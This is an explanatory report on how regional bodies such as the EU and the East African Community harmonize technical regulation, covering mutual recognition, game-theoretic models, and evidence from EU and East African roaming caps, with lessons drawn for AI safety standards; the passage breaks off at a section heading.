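# When regional bodies succeed at harmonizing technical regulation, with lessons for AI safety standards

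## What regional harmonization is and how success is measured

Regional harmonization of technical regulation is the effort of neighbouring states to replace their differing national rules on goods and services with common rules, or with rules they treat as equivalent. They usually work through a regional body, an organization of states with a treaty or similar mandate, such as the European Union (EU) or the East African Community (EAC). These bodies have worked on product standards, customs, medicines, mobile roaming and aviation safety, and several have now started work on artificial intelligence (AI). Harmonization is meant both to make trade cheaper and to protect the public, since a state with few inspectors and laboratories can use those of its neighbours.

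Suppose a factory in the EU makes a toy for two-year-olds and wants to sell it in the United States. Both require a compression test to see whether the toy breaks under pressure. The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016), a theoretical study, puts the threshold at 110 newtons in the EU and 111.3 in the United States. The difference is about the weight of a small apple and seems unlikely to make any child safer. But a test report at 110 newtons does not prove that the toy withstands 111.3, so the maker has to pay for another test. Japan and Australia required 114 newtons, and Canada had no compression test.

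The OECD study sorts the costs of such differences into three kinds. Specification costs come from changing the product, which can require a second production line, extra labour, and shorter, more expensive production runs. Conformity assessment costs come from proving that the product complies, and include laboratory fees and the cost of certificates, inspections and audits. Information costs come from finding out the rules and keeping up with them, and they grow when a state publishes its rules badly. A firm can still face conformity assessment costs when two states have identical rules, because the importing state may accept only tests from its own laboratories.

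The OECD has conceded that the size of these costs is largely unknown and probably varies a good deal by sector. Estimates tend to combine them with other costs. Daily Monitor (2026), a Ugandan newspaper, put the yearly cost of non-tariff barriers to EAC states at 1.7 to 2.8 percent of their combined GDP, but that figure includes import bans and extra fees as well as repeated testing.

### Rules, standards and proof of compliance

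The usual definitions of "technical regulation" and "standard" come from an annex to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. A technical regulation sets mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or how a firm makes it. A standard covers the same subjects, but compliance is voluntary and a recognized body approves it for common and repeated use. The WTO text concerns goods, but regional bodies often cover more. The East African Community's *Standardization, Quality Assurance, Metrology and Testing Act* (2006), for example, also counts services as products.

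A law can make a standard binding without changing its text. Under the EAC Act, the Community's Council of Ministers may declare a regional standard compulsory to prevent deception or to protect health, safety or the environment, and each state then has three months to put it into force. The EU instead puts essential requirements in law and the technical detail in standards.

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule or standard. In accreditation, an independent body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a given kind of test. Without accreditation, a regulator has little reason to believe a certificate from a foreign laboratory.

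### Four methods, from shallow to deep

States can cooperate without agreeing on a rule. In *An All-Star Approach to Regulatory Cooperation*, Bodén, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2022) compared the texts of 14 trade agreements for Sweden's National Board of Trade and found commitments ranging from exchanging information to jointly developing regulations. They warn that real agreements mix several methods, so the methods below are ordered by depth of cooperation, and a state need not adopt them in sequence.

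Under **information exchange**, states tell each other what regulations they are planning but remain free to regulate as they like. WTO members must notify a draft technical regulation when it departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and some of the agreements that Bodén and colleagues examined add a comment period of at least 60 days. The EAC Act also requires states to give their partners 60 days' notice before a new national regulation takes effect. In the toy case, the two regulators would have seen each other's number before setting their own.

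**Reliance** means that a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but makes the final decision itself. The American authority would read the European test file, perhaps ask for one further test, and then approve or refuse the toy. This saves work without transferring authority, which makes it attractive to a small agency, but the agency still needs people who can read the file and notice when it does not fit local conditions.

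**Mutual recognition** goes further, because one state accepts a product or test result on the strength of another state's approval. It takes two forms. When states recognize each other's conformity assessment, a European laboratory tests the toy at the American threshold of 111.3 newtons and the United States accepts the certificate. The rules still differ, and the maker avoids only the repeated test. When states recognize each other's rules, the United States admits a toy that has passed at the European threshold of 110 newtons. Australia and New Zealand have the widest arrangement of this second form in the Swedish comparison. A firm may sell in one country almost anything it may legally sell in the other, with listed exemptions.

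Both forms need a great deal of trust, and Bodén and colleagues note that states seldom grant recognition without extra conditions. Under the EAC Act, for example, a state must accept test results from a partner's designated laboratory if that laboratory is accredited. Otherwise, it may accept them by agreement. Accreditation was scarce in much of Africa when Wood (2017) surveyed the south of the continent in *A practical agenda for reducing technical barriers to trade in SADC*. Only two of the 15 states then in the Southern African Development Community (SADC), South Africa and Mauritius, had their own accreditation body.

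**A single common rule** is the deepest method. Every state applies the same text, so the toy has one threshold and the specification cost disappears, though the testing cost may remain. Evidently for this reason, the EAC Act combines common standards with recognition. States must treat their partners' product certification marks as equal to their own. Where a standard is compulsory, they must also admit any product that another state's regulator has approved, without additional requirements. This second duty begins only once the states have aligned their methods of conformity assessment, which is a major limitation.

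### The regional bodies

Seven bodies provide the most important evidence on harmonization. They differ more in what happens after their members reach an agreement than in their stated aims.

| Body | Members, December 2026 | Legal force of decisions | Role of the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (EU) | 27 | Regulations apply directly; directives bind states to a result | The Commission proposes laws, monitors states and can take them to court |
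| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 11 | States decide by consensus; agreements bind those that ratify them | Coordinates and monitors, without power to enforce |
| East African Community (EAC) | 8 | Community Acts bind states; a regional court hears disputes | Supports committees and keeps the catalogue of standards |
| Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) | 12 | Regulations apply directly; directives bind states to a result | The Commission proposes rules and monitors them |
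| Southern African Development Community (SADC) | 16 | Protocols bind the states that ratify them | Convenes and coordinates |
| Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) | 21 | Council regulations bind all members; directives bind them to a result | Drafts, convenes and monitors |
| African Union (AU) | 55 | Treaties bind the states that ratify them; strategies and frameworks do not bind | The Commission drafts and convenes |

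The membership of regional bodies changes over time. The EAC had three member states, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, at the time of its 2006 Act. It now has eight, with more than 300 million people, according to allAfrica's *EAC At a Crossroads* (2026). Memberships also overlap. The Democratic Republic of Congo belongs to the EAC, SADC and COMESA as well as the AU, so more than one body can make rules for it on the same matter.

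The third column of the table describes formal powers, and in these ECOWAS resembles the EU. ECOWAS's *The Commission* lists a Court of Justice and a Parliament alongside the Commission. But binding agreements achieve little if they don't commit anyone to anything definite. OECD's *Bilateral and Regional Trade Agreements and Technical Barriers to Trade*, an older survey of eight African agreements, found their provisions on technical barriers mostly broad and non-prescriptive. Staff also matter. Wood described most of SADC's standards bodies as meeting places for national officials, often dependent on donors to pay for the meetings. The exception was a regional accreditation service founded in 2007, which did operational work and had accredited organizations in eight countries, but its funding was due to run out.

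### Adoption, implementation and effect

A harmonization effort can succeed at three levels. Adoption means states have agreed on a rule and written it into their own regulations. Implementation means officials, laboratories and firms apply it in practice. Effect means the rule has changed an outcome, such as a price, the waiting time at a border or the number of accidents.

Regional bodies report mostly on adoption, because it is easy to count. The East African Community's *Realising the SQMT Act Objectives* reports 1,878 harmonized standards by July 2022. The 2006 Act gives states six months to adopt each one word for word and to withdraw any national standard on the same subject. National adoption rose from 45 percent in 2018, eleven years after the Act took effect, to more than 87 percent by 2022. These figures are the Community's own, and it says that standards-related barriers fell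 as a result but does not give a count of them. At the continental level, the African standards body ARSO has harmonized more than 2,700 standards, but its secretary general said that this was not enough unless countries adopt and implement them, as The Standard's *Countries shift focus on standardisation to drive intra-African trade* reports.

A signed text is weak evidence of success because signing is easy for a government. The difficulty comes later, when an agency has to give up an inspection fee or trust a certificate that it did not issue. For example, Tanzania's food and drugs authority required exporters from other EAC states to register, relabel and retest goods that already carried a certificate from home. The complaint dates from 2003 and appears as *NTB-000-653* in the register of trade barriers that the EAC, COMESA and SADC share. The 2006 Act should have settled the matter,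 but in 2014 the regional standards committee was still asking the authority to review its neighbours' food controls to build confidence in them. In January 2018 Tanzania reported that it did recognize its partners' marks, yet the complaint stayed open. It closed in August 2019, when Tanzania announced that it had disbanded the authority and that the requirements had therefore lapsed. The register correctly marks the case "resolved", although the regional rule had little to do with resolving it.

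Wider adoption since then has not ended such cases. In September 2023 the Kenya Bureau of Standards seized grain storage bags from A to Z Textile Mills, a Tanzanian manufacturer, at the Namanga border post. According to the company, the bags had a Tanzanian certificate of conformity to the common East African standard. Kenya held them for 20 days and tested a sample, which passed. The company put its loss on warehouse rent and reloading at 1.67 million Tanzanian shillings, under $700. The loss was small, but the exporter had met every requirement of the regional system. The two sides later agreed to abide by the Act. ECOWAS has had similar trouble with mobile roaming, where only some states applied the common regulation.

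Effect is the hardest level to establish. In 2026 David Beer, the head of TradeMark Africa, which runs trade programmes in the region, told business leaders that the time taken by conformity assessment in East Africa had fallen from seven months to four over five years and that compliance costs had halved. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya factories, farms hit by standards hurdles in Africa* reports the figures, along with Beer's complaint that exporters still go through a different process for each country. If the figures are right, the improvement is important, but they do not show how much of it came from common standards, since better laboratories or simpler paperwork in each country could have had the same result. Separating these causes would require comparing products or border posts that the common rules reached with others that they did not.

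Other indicators point the opposite way. The EAC's average time to resolve a complaint about a trade barrier rose from 76 days in 2021 to 274 days in 2024, according to Secretariat figures in the Daily Monitor. Governments may have become less willing to give way, or officials may have dealt with the easy complaints first and now have the hard ones left. Inspections can also delay trade, since a common standard for maize does not shorten the queue at the border if each country inspects the maize in its own way. In 2026, officials were still drafting common border inspection procedures for farm goods, which make up about 65 percent of trade within the bloc, according to Zawya's *East African Community to harmonise inspections for major agricultural exports*.

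### What an AI safety requirement contains

An AI safety requirement is a duty to test, document, limit or monitor an AI system in order to prevent harm. It usually has several parts. In a risk assessment, the developer works out what harm the system could do, to whom, and how likely and severe it would be. Capability testing establishes what the system can do, including things its makers never intended, such as breaking into computer networks. Documentation records how the developer built and tested the system and what its limits are, so that a regulator or customer can check. Incident reporting means that the developer or user must tell an authority when something goes wrong. Oversight after release requires an authority that can restrict or withdraw the system. As with toys, the legal duty is a technical regulation, a published test method is a standard, and running the test to show compliance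 is conformity assessment. According to the OECD study, cooperation is particularly important for emerging technologies, because governments must pay to change long-established rules, and that cost can cancel the gain from cheaper trade.

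## What economic and political theory predicts

Whether a state applies a common rule after signing it depends a good deal on what it would gain by breaking the rule. In a coordination problem, every state gains when all use the same rule, and none gains by using a different one. In a cooperation problem, every state gains when all comply, but each does even better by cheating while the others comply. A regional body needs much more power to solve a cooperation problem than a coordination problem.

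### Two payoff tables

Suppose two neighbouring states must each choose between plug designs A and B. Each cell in the tables below gives state 1's payoff first and state 2's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both use A, a state that switches to B sees its payoff fall from 3 to 0, so nobody has to police the agreement. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of which side of the road people drive on, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Gibraltar changed sides in 1929 to match Spain, and Sweden changed in 1967 to match its neighbours. The main danger is that both states get stuck on B, since neither can profitably move to A alone. A secretariat that only convenes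 meetings can help with that.

If the same two states agree to accept each other's test certificates, each can then keep the promise or find reasons to retest imports. Retesting protects a state's own factories and brings in laboratory fees.

| | State 2 accepts | State 2 retests |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 accepts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 retests** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 does better by retesting whatever state 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if state 2 does not retest, and 1 instead of 0 if state 2 does. State 2 is in the same position, so both retest and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither retested. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Signing a treaty does not by itself change the payoffs. Kenya's seizure of certified Tanzanian grain bags fits this pattern, although Kenya could have acted the same way out of honest doubt about Tanzanian testing.

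States can deter cheating by threatening to punish it. Barrett argues that the threat must be severe enough to deter and also credible, meaning that the states that carry it out are better off doing so. Two states can manage this fairly easily, because each can stop accepting the other's certificates if the other stops accepting its own. In a larger group, members who suspend an arrangement to punish one cheat also lose what they gain from everyone else, so the threat is less credible. This is one reason to expect more from regional agreements than from global ones.

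States can also choose a rule that is harder to cheat on. For decades, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers could flush into the sea with their ballast water, which was almost impossible to monitor. In the 1970s an international convention, MARPOL, required separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors can check for these tanks in port, and ports can turn away ships that lack them. As more ports did so, shipowners had more reason to comply, which turned a cooperation problem into something close to a coordination problem. By November 2003 the convention had 127 parties with almost 97 percent of the world's shipping tonnage, and Barrett describes compliance with the tank rule as perfect.

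Product rules can pose either problem. In a model by Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, governments are tempted to write product rules that draw firms into their own territory. If the products harm nobody but their buyers, mutual recognition is enough to remove the temptation, but a ban on discriminating against foreign goods is not. *The (Limited) Role of Regulatory Harmonization in International Goods and Services Markets* argues that a single rule is usually worse than tolerating differences and using mutual recognition where it suits. The exception is technical compatibility, as with the plugs. This is a serious objection to making a common text the goal, because states may have good reasons to differ.

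### Spillovers against differences in preference

Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions* (2005), model the choice between a common policy and a policy of one's own. Each country spends an amount g on a public good, and its welfare is

U = y − g + α·H(g + β·G)

Here y is income, G is what the other members spend, and H rises with the amount of the good, but ever more slowly. α measures how much the country values the good, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the others' spending that spills over to the country. Only members receive spillovers. In a "rigid union," all members adopt the same g, which majority voting sets at the median member's preferred level.

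A country joins if the spillovers are worth more to it than the freedom to set its own policy. Members therefore have neighbouring preferences, with no country in between left out, and larger spillovers support a larger union. Under majority vote, existing members admit a newcomer only if it would not move the median member's preferred policy much. Two candidates on opposite sides of the median may be admitted together, since they leave it roughly where it was. A unanimity rule makes entry harder still.

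The model also predicts that if a union can vote on any subject, countries that expect the median member to centralize too much do not join. A union that commits in advance to a short list of subjects, those with the strongest spillovers, attracts at least as many members, and a majority of them prefer it.

Alesina and colleagues then consider ways to relax uniformity. A minimum floor lets each country do more than the common level, which makes membership attractive to countries with strong preferences for the good. But the other members vote for a lower floor because they expect those countries to do more anyway. The countries that care most about the good may therefore be the only ones to oppose replacing a uniform level with a floor. Subsidies between members can in principle produce the ideal outcome, but only if the median member's spending matches the average. A subset of members can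 also go ahead on its own, as with the euro.

The model fits technical regulation only loosely. A minimum standard works when a country benefits from its neighbours' protection, as with cleaner air, but it does little for an exporter if the strictest state still requires its own test. The model also assumes that members carry out what the union decides, so it can explain which states join but not why states sign a rule and then fail to apply it.

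### An invented example with five states

This hypothetical example shows how a state's preferred strictness and its number of partners affect what it gains or loses from a common rule. Five states want a safety rule of strictness 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the common rule is set at 4, the median preference. A state that adopts the common rule loses the squared distance between 4 and its preferred strictness, and gains 2 for each other state that adopts it. A state that stays out keeps its own rule and gets 0.

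| Preferred strictness | Loss under a rule of 4 | Net payoff if the first four join | Net payoff if all five join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| 9 | 25 | 0 (outside) | 8 − 25 = −17 |
| **Total** | | **18** | **9** |

The first four states join because each gets more than 0. The fifth stays out because it would lose 17. The arrangement is stable, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Theorists of environmental treaties use this definition of stability, and *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies it to disease control.

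The other four states would not gain enough from the fifth state's entry to compensate it for joining. Each would get one more partner, worth 2, for a total gain of 8, but the fifth state needs 17. A different rule would not help either. With four partners worth 8 in total, a state can tolerate a rule at most 2.83 away from its preference, so no rule would suit both the state at 2, which would accept nothing above 4.83, and the state at 9, which would accept nothing below 6.17. If each partner were worth more than 3.125, the other four could compensate the fifth state and still gain, and above 6.25 it would join without compensation.

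If the state at 2 also faces an implementation cost of 3, for inspectors and a laboratory, its payoff in the four-state group falls from 2 to −1 and it drops out. Each of the other three members then loses a partner worth 2, for a total loss of 6. A payment of just over 1 would keep the state in. Even if the other three paid the whole cost of 3, they would be 3 better off than if it left.

Any one of the three would gain from paying the shortfall alone, but each would prefer that another did. If the implementation cost were above 4, none of them would gain from paying alone, so they would have to pool their money. Above 8, the help would cost more than the partner receiving it is worth. In this example, making up for a partner's lack of capacity costs far less than paying a partner to accept a rule it disagrees with.

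### Weakest links and best shots

How much one state's failure hurts the others depends on how their efforts combine. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of such a good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. The smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets of a weakest-link good, and the largest sets the amount of a best-shot good. If three states contribute efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the supply is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

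Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods than under the sum rule, and worse for best-shot goods. A state that contributes less to a weakest-link good lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it gains little from free riding. With a best-shot good, each state can hope that another will supply it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same ordering when they tested the three rules experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

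But this reassuring result for weakest-link goods concerns willingness, and a weak state may be willing but unable. Barrett's main example is smallpox. Every country had to eliminate the disease before any could stop vaccinating, and the incentives were strong enough that coordination should have sufficed, but some poor countries lacked the means. Outside help of roughly $100 million over about ten years brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, yet the campaign nearly failed. Only about a third of the help came from mandatory contributions, and the voluntary money trickled in even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. By contrast, a treaty requires contributions to the fund that pays developing countries to stop using ozone-destroying chemicals, and that fund had raised $1.6 billion without substantial non-payment.

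Regional regulation includes both weakest-link and best-shot goods. In a customs union where goods move freely after entry, the border post with the weakest checks sets the level of protection for every member, and AI safety may be similar if one badly controlled system can harm all. A test method or a reference laboratory is closer to a best-shot good, since one capable state can supply it for the region. Roaming charges are neither, because a state that caps what its operators charge visitors mostly benefits its neighbours' subscribers.

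### Who asks for the rule, and who enforces it

These models treat each state as a single actor with a fixed preference. The political scientist Walter Mattli was more interested in where the pressure to integrate comes from and why so many attempts have failed. In *Explaining regional integration*, the theory chapter of *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999), he argues that market forces matter more than traditional political science allowed but cannot explain the outcome without institutions.

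On the demand side, firms must expect to gain enough from a wider market to press their governments for common rules. On the supply side, governments need a leading state, which can help them coordinate by choosing one rule where several would work, and can compensate the losers with payments like those in the five-state example. Prussia played this role in the nineteenth-century German customs union. Institutions that monitor and enforce the rules address the prisoners' dilemma by making it harder for members to cheat.

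The leading-state condition is difficult to test. South Africa is by far the largest economy in SADC and Nigeria has long dominated ECOWAS, yet both bodies have had trouble getting their rules applied. Mattli's argument can accommodate this if a leader must be willing to lead as well as large, but a fair test would then have to identify willingness before the outcome is known. The role of business demand is similarly hard to test, since firms may lobby for European rules because those rules already work.

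Governments can still sign agreements where enforcement is weak. In *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation*, Biffi (2025) explains vague commitments on product rules as "deferred contracting", in which states agree in general terms and leave the costly details for later. Poorer countries also seem to bind themselves less. In *The Political Economy of Deep Integration*, Maggi and Ossa (2021) use a World Bank database to show that trade agreements between rich countries contain almost 20 legally enforceable provisions on average, compared with about nine in agreements between poor countries.

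### When business wants the wrong rule

Mattli counts business demand as a help to integration. For the public it can be a danger, depending on what the rule covers. Maggi and Ossa (2020), in *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?*, consider a world of many small countries that have already removed their tariffs and whose governments give extra weight to producers' profits. They distinguish rules on a product's features from rules on how a factory makes it. (They call both "standards", though they mean binding rules.)

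If one small country loosens its safety rules for toys, the world price hardly moves, so its toymakers gain almost nothing and have little reason to lobby. If many countries loosen their rules together, toys become cheaper to buy, demand grows, and the price producers receive after paying for safety rises everywhere. Toymakers in every country therefore want the same thing from international negotiations, which increases their combined influence. With rules on factory emissions, each country's producers want loose rules at home and strict ones abroad, so the lobbies oppose each other and negotiations weaken their influence.

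The published version of *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (Maggi and Ossa, 2023) concludes that when lobbies are strong enough, agreements on product rules deregulate too much and reduce welfare, while agreements on production rules tighten regulation and raise welfare. The 2020 version also concludes that an agreement on production rules can still do harm when lobbies are moderately strong.

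The model leaves out products that cause harm across borders, and governments that sign agreements to resist their own lobbies. Either would strengthen the case for an agreement on product rules. A later model also weakens the warning. In *Harmonization...What Else?*, Maggi and Mrázová (2024) assume that firms pay a fixed cost when national rules differ, and find only limited support for the claim that corporate lobbying produces harmful harmonization. In their model, states can adopt the same rule without an agreement, so measures of success may credit a regional body with convergence that would have happened anyway. That shared rule may also be inefficient, in which case a useful agreement might protect differences between national rules.

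### Predictions the evidence can test

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and cooperation | Compatibility rules last without enforcement; promises to accept foreign tests do not | States accept each other's tests for years with nobody monitoring them |
| Alesina and colleagues | States with similar preferences join, and narrow mandates attract more of them | States with extreme preferences join and comply without payment or exemptions |
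| Implementation costs, as in the five-state example | Help raises implementation where a state accepts the rule but cannot afford it | States that receive help do no better than similar states that do not |
| Weakest-link and best-shot goods | The weakest inspectorate limits shared protection; one strong agency can supply methods for all | Protection follows the average effort of the members |
| Mattli | Rules take hold where firms want them, a large state leads and someone enforces | Rules take hold without business demand or a leader |
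| Maggi and Ossa | Where producers are powerful, common product rules are looser than the national rules they replace | Common product rules become stricter despite strong lobbying |

We cannot determine from theory alone which of these forces is large. In the five-state example, halving the value of a partner from 2 to 1 makes the state at 2 leave even with no implementation cost, and we cannot derive from the theory which value is more accurate for toys or medicines.

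It also cannot show why a particular state has failed to apply a rule. The state at 9 stays out because it disagrees with the rule and the state at 2 leaves because it cannot afford to comply, but a regional register would list both as not applying it. Asking the governments may not reveal the reason, because one that dislikes a rule has an incentive to say it cannot afford to comply if saying so attracts funding.

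## Price and traffic data from mobile roaming

Mobile roaming, the use of a phone on a foreign network, provides unusually good evidence on regional rules because the outcome is a price and operators count every minute and megabyte.

### Why a regulator acting alone leaves prices high

When a Kenyan subscriber makes a call in Rwanda, a Rwandan network carries it and bills the subscriber's home operator a wholesale charge. The Kenyan operator then bills the subscriber a retail charge. Each operator can add a mark-up because few people choose a phone contract for its roaming prices. Some governments also add a surcharge on international calls. *East Africa One Network Area roaming initiative* (Horvitz and Forge, 2016), a case study for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), cites figures from southern Africa in which roaming revenue was about 12 times its cost for voice calls and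 56 times for data.

A national regulator can cap what its networks charge for carrying foreign visitors' calls. But its own operators then bear the cost and the visitors benefit, while its citizens travelling abroad still pay whatever the foreign network charges. It could instead cap the retail price its operators charge their customers abroad, but the operators would still owe the foreign wholesale charge and might stop offering the service.

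Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rwandan and Kenyan networks charge each other's operators 40 cents a minute for roaming, and Rwanda alone caps its charge at 7 cents. If Kenyans use a million minutes in Rwanda, Rwandan networks lose $330,000 to Kenyan operators and their customers. If Kenya adopts the same cap and Rwandans use a million minutes there, Rwandan operators save $330,000 on their own customers' calls, and travellers from both countries can pay less. But if Kenyans use three million minutes in Rwanda and Rwandans use only one million in Kenya, Rwandan networks lose $990,000 while Rwandan operators still save only $330,000. A common cap is worthwhile for the region because each country's cap benefits the other's operators and customers, but a country with many visitors may still lose from it.

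Horvitz and Forge add a legal reason to act through a regional body. A roaming discount offered only to neighbouring countries may breach the WTO rule that a member must treat all other members' services equally, but states can defend the discount more easily if it is part of a regional trade agreement.

### Europe: a large rise in use and a less certain gain

The EU began to cap roaming charges in 2007 and tightened the caps in steps. In June 2017 it banned retail surcharges on roaming throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), so travellers paid their domestic price. Regulators call this "roam like at home". The wholesale cap on data fell from €1 a megabyte in 2009 to 5 cents just before the ban and 0.77 cents after it.

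The rule let an operator add a small surcharge if a customer appeared to be roaming permanently on a cheap foreign contract, after monitoring use over at least four months and issuing a warning. An operator that could not afford to provide roaming without surcharges could ask its national regulator for an exemption.

*Evaluating the Impact of Price Caps* (Canzian, Mazzarella and colleagues, 2021) analyses quarterly figures from 105 operators for late 2016 to early 2019. A simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the rule's effect, since people were using more mobile data everywhere. The study therefore compares roaming within the EEA with roaming by the same operators' customers in the rest of the world, where the rule did not apply. If use had doubled outside the EEA and risen sixfold inside it, the estimated effect of the rule would be a threefold rise. The method assumes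 that without the rule both kinds of traffic would have grown at the same rate.

By this method, the rule raised voice roaming by about 116 percent and data roaming by about 247 percent for a typical operator. The increase was immediate and tended to be larger where old prices were higher.

Canzian and colleagues then estimated what the change was worth to consumers:

gain = p₀q₀ + ½·p₀·Δq

Here p₀ is the old surcharge, q₀ is the old amount of use, and Δq is the increase in use. Travellers save the full surcharge on calls they would have made anyway. The new calls count at half the surcharge because callers valued some of them at nearly the old price and others at hardly anything. This assumes demand rises in a straight line as the price falls.

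| Effect per year | € million |
|---|---|
| Consumers' gain on existing use | +886 |
| Consumers' gain on new use | +1,100 |
| Operators' retail profit | −1,361 |
| Operators' wholesale profit | +308 |
| **Net gain** | **+933** |

Consumers gained almost €2 billion, but much of this was a transfer from operators. Virtual operators, which sell phone service without owning a network, were in the worst position because they paid for their customers' roaming but couldn't earn money from foreign visitors.

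The net gain depends a good deal on the assumption that demand follows a straight line. With other shapes of demand, Canzian and colleagues estimate that consumers gained between about €0.9 billion and €3.1 billion. At the bottom of that range, operators would have lost about €170 million more than consumers gained. That case is extreme, because the new use would have to be worth almost nothing to travellers, but it means the data alone do not establish a net benefit. The data also cover only two quarters before the change, October 2016 to March 2017, which is weak evidence that the two kinds of traffic had been growing at similar rates.

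Critics had warned that operators would recover their losses by raising domestic prices. Canzian and colleagues compared domestic prices in 24 EEA countries with those in 12 other rich countries and found no statistically significant rise. For people who make few calls, they estimated a rise of about 11 percent, with a margin of error that runs from a small fall to a rise of around 30 percent. These results don't rule out a rise, but a large one seems unlikely because roaming within the EEA had brought in only about 4 percent as much as domestic service.

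Three of the five authors worked for the European Commission, which had introduced the rule and helped pay for the study, so an independent check is useful. In *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Internet Access*, Quinn, Godinho de Matos and Peukert (2023) used records of individual customers from one large operator in an unnamed EU country. Before the change, customers travelling in the EEA used an average of 31 megabytes a day. This rose by about 40 megabytes as soon as surcharges ended, while use by customers travelling outside it stayed at about 7 megabytes. The increase was slightly larger between September to December 2016 and the same months of 2017, so the season does not explain it. They also checked whether travellers had switched from free Wi-Fi to roaming, and found no drop in European visitors' use of Milan's public hotspots.

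Quinn and colleagues also estimate a consumer gain of about €2 billion, but the match is partly coincidence. Their figure covers only mobile data, and only from June to December 2017. Lacking price records, they assumed operators charged the legal maximum of 5 cents a megabyte, whereas the operators' figures in the Canzian study imply an average of about 1 cent. At 1 cent, the gain of €2.44 per traveller per day would shrink to roughly 50 cents. Both studies show that use rose sharply and immediately, but neither provides strong support for the other's estimate of what the rise was worth.

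The EU has kept the arrangement. A 2022 regulation again cut the wholesale caps substantially, according to a review by the Council of the EU.

### East Africa: lower prices and disguised calls

East African governments tried to get a similar result within months. In May 2014 a summit of the Northern Corridor, a group of states linked by infrastructure projects, ordered a "One Network Area" by the end of the year. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda committed first. South Sudan, which did not yet belong to the EAC, joined them in January 2015.

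The order drew its legal force from the EAC treaty, which gives Community law precedence over national law and makes the Council of Ministers' decisions binding on member states. The Council adopted the roaming rules in November 2014, and the heads of state endorsed them in February 2015, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). Operators could charge each other at most 7 US cents a minute and their customers at most 10. Receiving a call was to be free, and governments were to remove their surcharges on calls within the region.

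Regulators based the caps on prices that operators had already agreed with one another. They took the lowest wholesale price in each country, and these averaged 7.63 cents, including surcharges. The highest prices averaged 98 cents. In Tanzania, the highest retail price for a call to another EAC state was about 60 times the lowest, a gap much too large to be due to differences in cost. Many operators supported the plan, perhaps because they wanted to end the surcharges, which in some cases more than doubled the cost of roaming.

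Roaming prices fell quickly. Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, charged its customers 85 to 90 Kenyan shillings a minute to call home from Uganda or Rwanda in 2013, and 10 by the end of 2015. Prices fell less for customers of some other operators, because several companies had already introduced their own regional tariffs. The best evidence that lower prices led to more calls comes from October 2014, when Kenya and Rwanda began to apply the scheme and roaming tariffs in Rwanda dropped by 84 percent. Within a week, roaming traffic between the two countries rose from about 10,000 minutes a day to nearly 25,000, and little else could have changed so much in that time.

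Over the longer run, Horvitz and Forge report that cross-border voice traffic tripled in Kenya and Uganda and grew nearly fivefold in Rwanda and thirtyfold in South Sudan. South Sudan started from a low base. Its traffic with Rwanda, for example, had rarely exceeded 15,000 minutes a month in either direction. The cost to operators seems to have been small. At the only operator that disclosed its revenue, roaming's share of that revenue fell from 1.34 percent in 2014 to 1.10 percent in 2015.

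But some of the growth came from outside calls disguised as regional ones. Suppose someone in London calls Kampala. Uganda adds a tax surcharge because the call comes from outside the region. A smuggler can avoid the surcharge by sending the call over the internet to South Sudan, where a "SIM box", a device holding many prepaid SIM cards, places it again as a local subscriber's call. Uganda's network then records a regional call, and the smuggler keeps part of the price difference.

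According to figures from Ugandan operators, incoming calls from outside the region fell from about 26 million minutes a month to 16 million between January 2014 and July 2015, while calls from the One Network Area rose from 6 million to 30 million. If all of the lost 10 million minutes a month were disguised as regional calls, they would account for about two-fifths of the regional growth. The true share could be higher, because cheap smuggling routes may have attracted extra calls, or lower, because callers were also moving to internet services.

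The uneven growth in traffic is also suspicious. In the first five months of 2015, calls from Rwanda to Uganda grew by 529 percent, while calls from Uganda to Rwanda grew by only 86 percent. Real travellers and traders would probably have produced more even growth. However, traffic data cannot show whether the growth was genuine, because a successfully disguised call looks the same as a real one.

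The loss to the treasury was easier to see. According to an operator's figures, excise duty due in Uganda fell from $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2015 to an estimated $0.7 million in the fourth. Horvitz and Forge argue that the gap between domestic and international call prices caused this fraud and that the One Network Area only exposed it. They are right that SIM boxes would be profitable without the scheme, but the exemption gave smugglers a cheap way to route calls into the country with the high tax. The ministers' advisers had recommended that states also harmonize their telecom taxes, but the states did not do so.

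### From the 2018 breakdown to the search for a new framework

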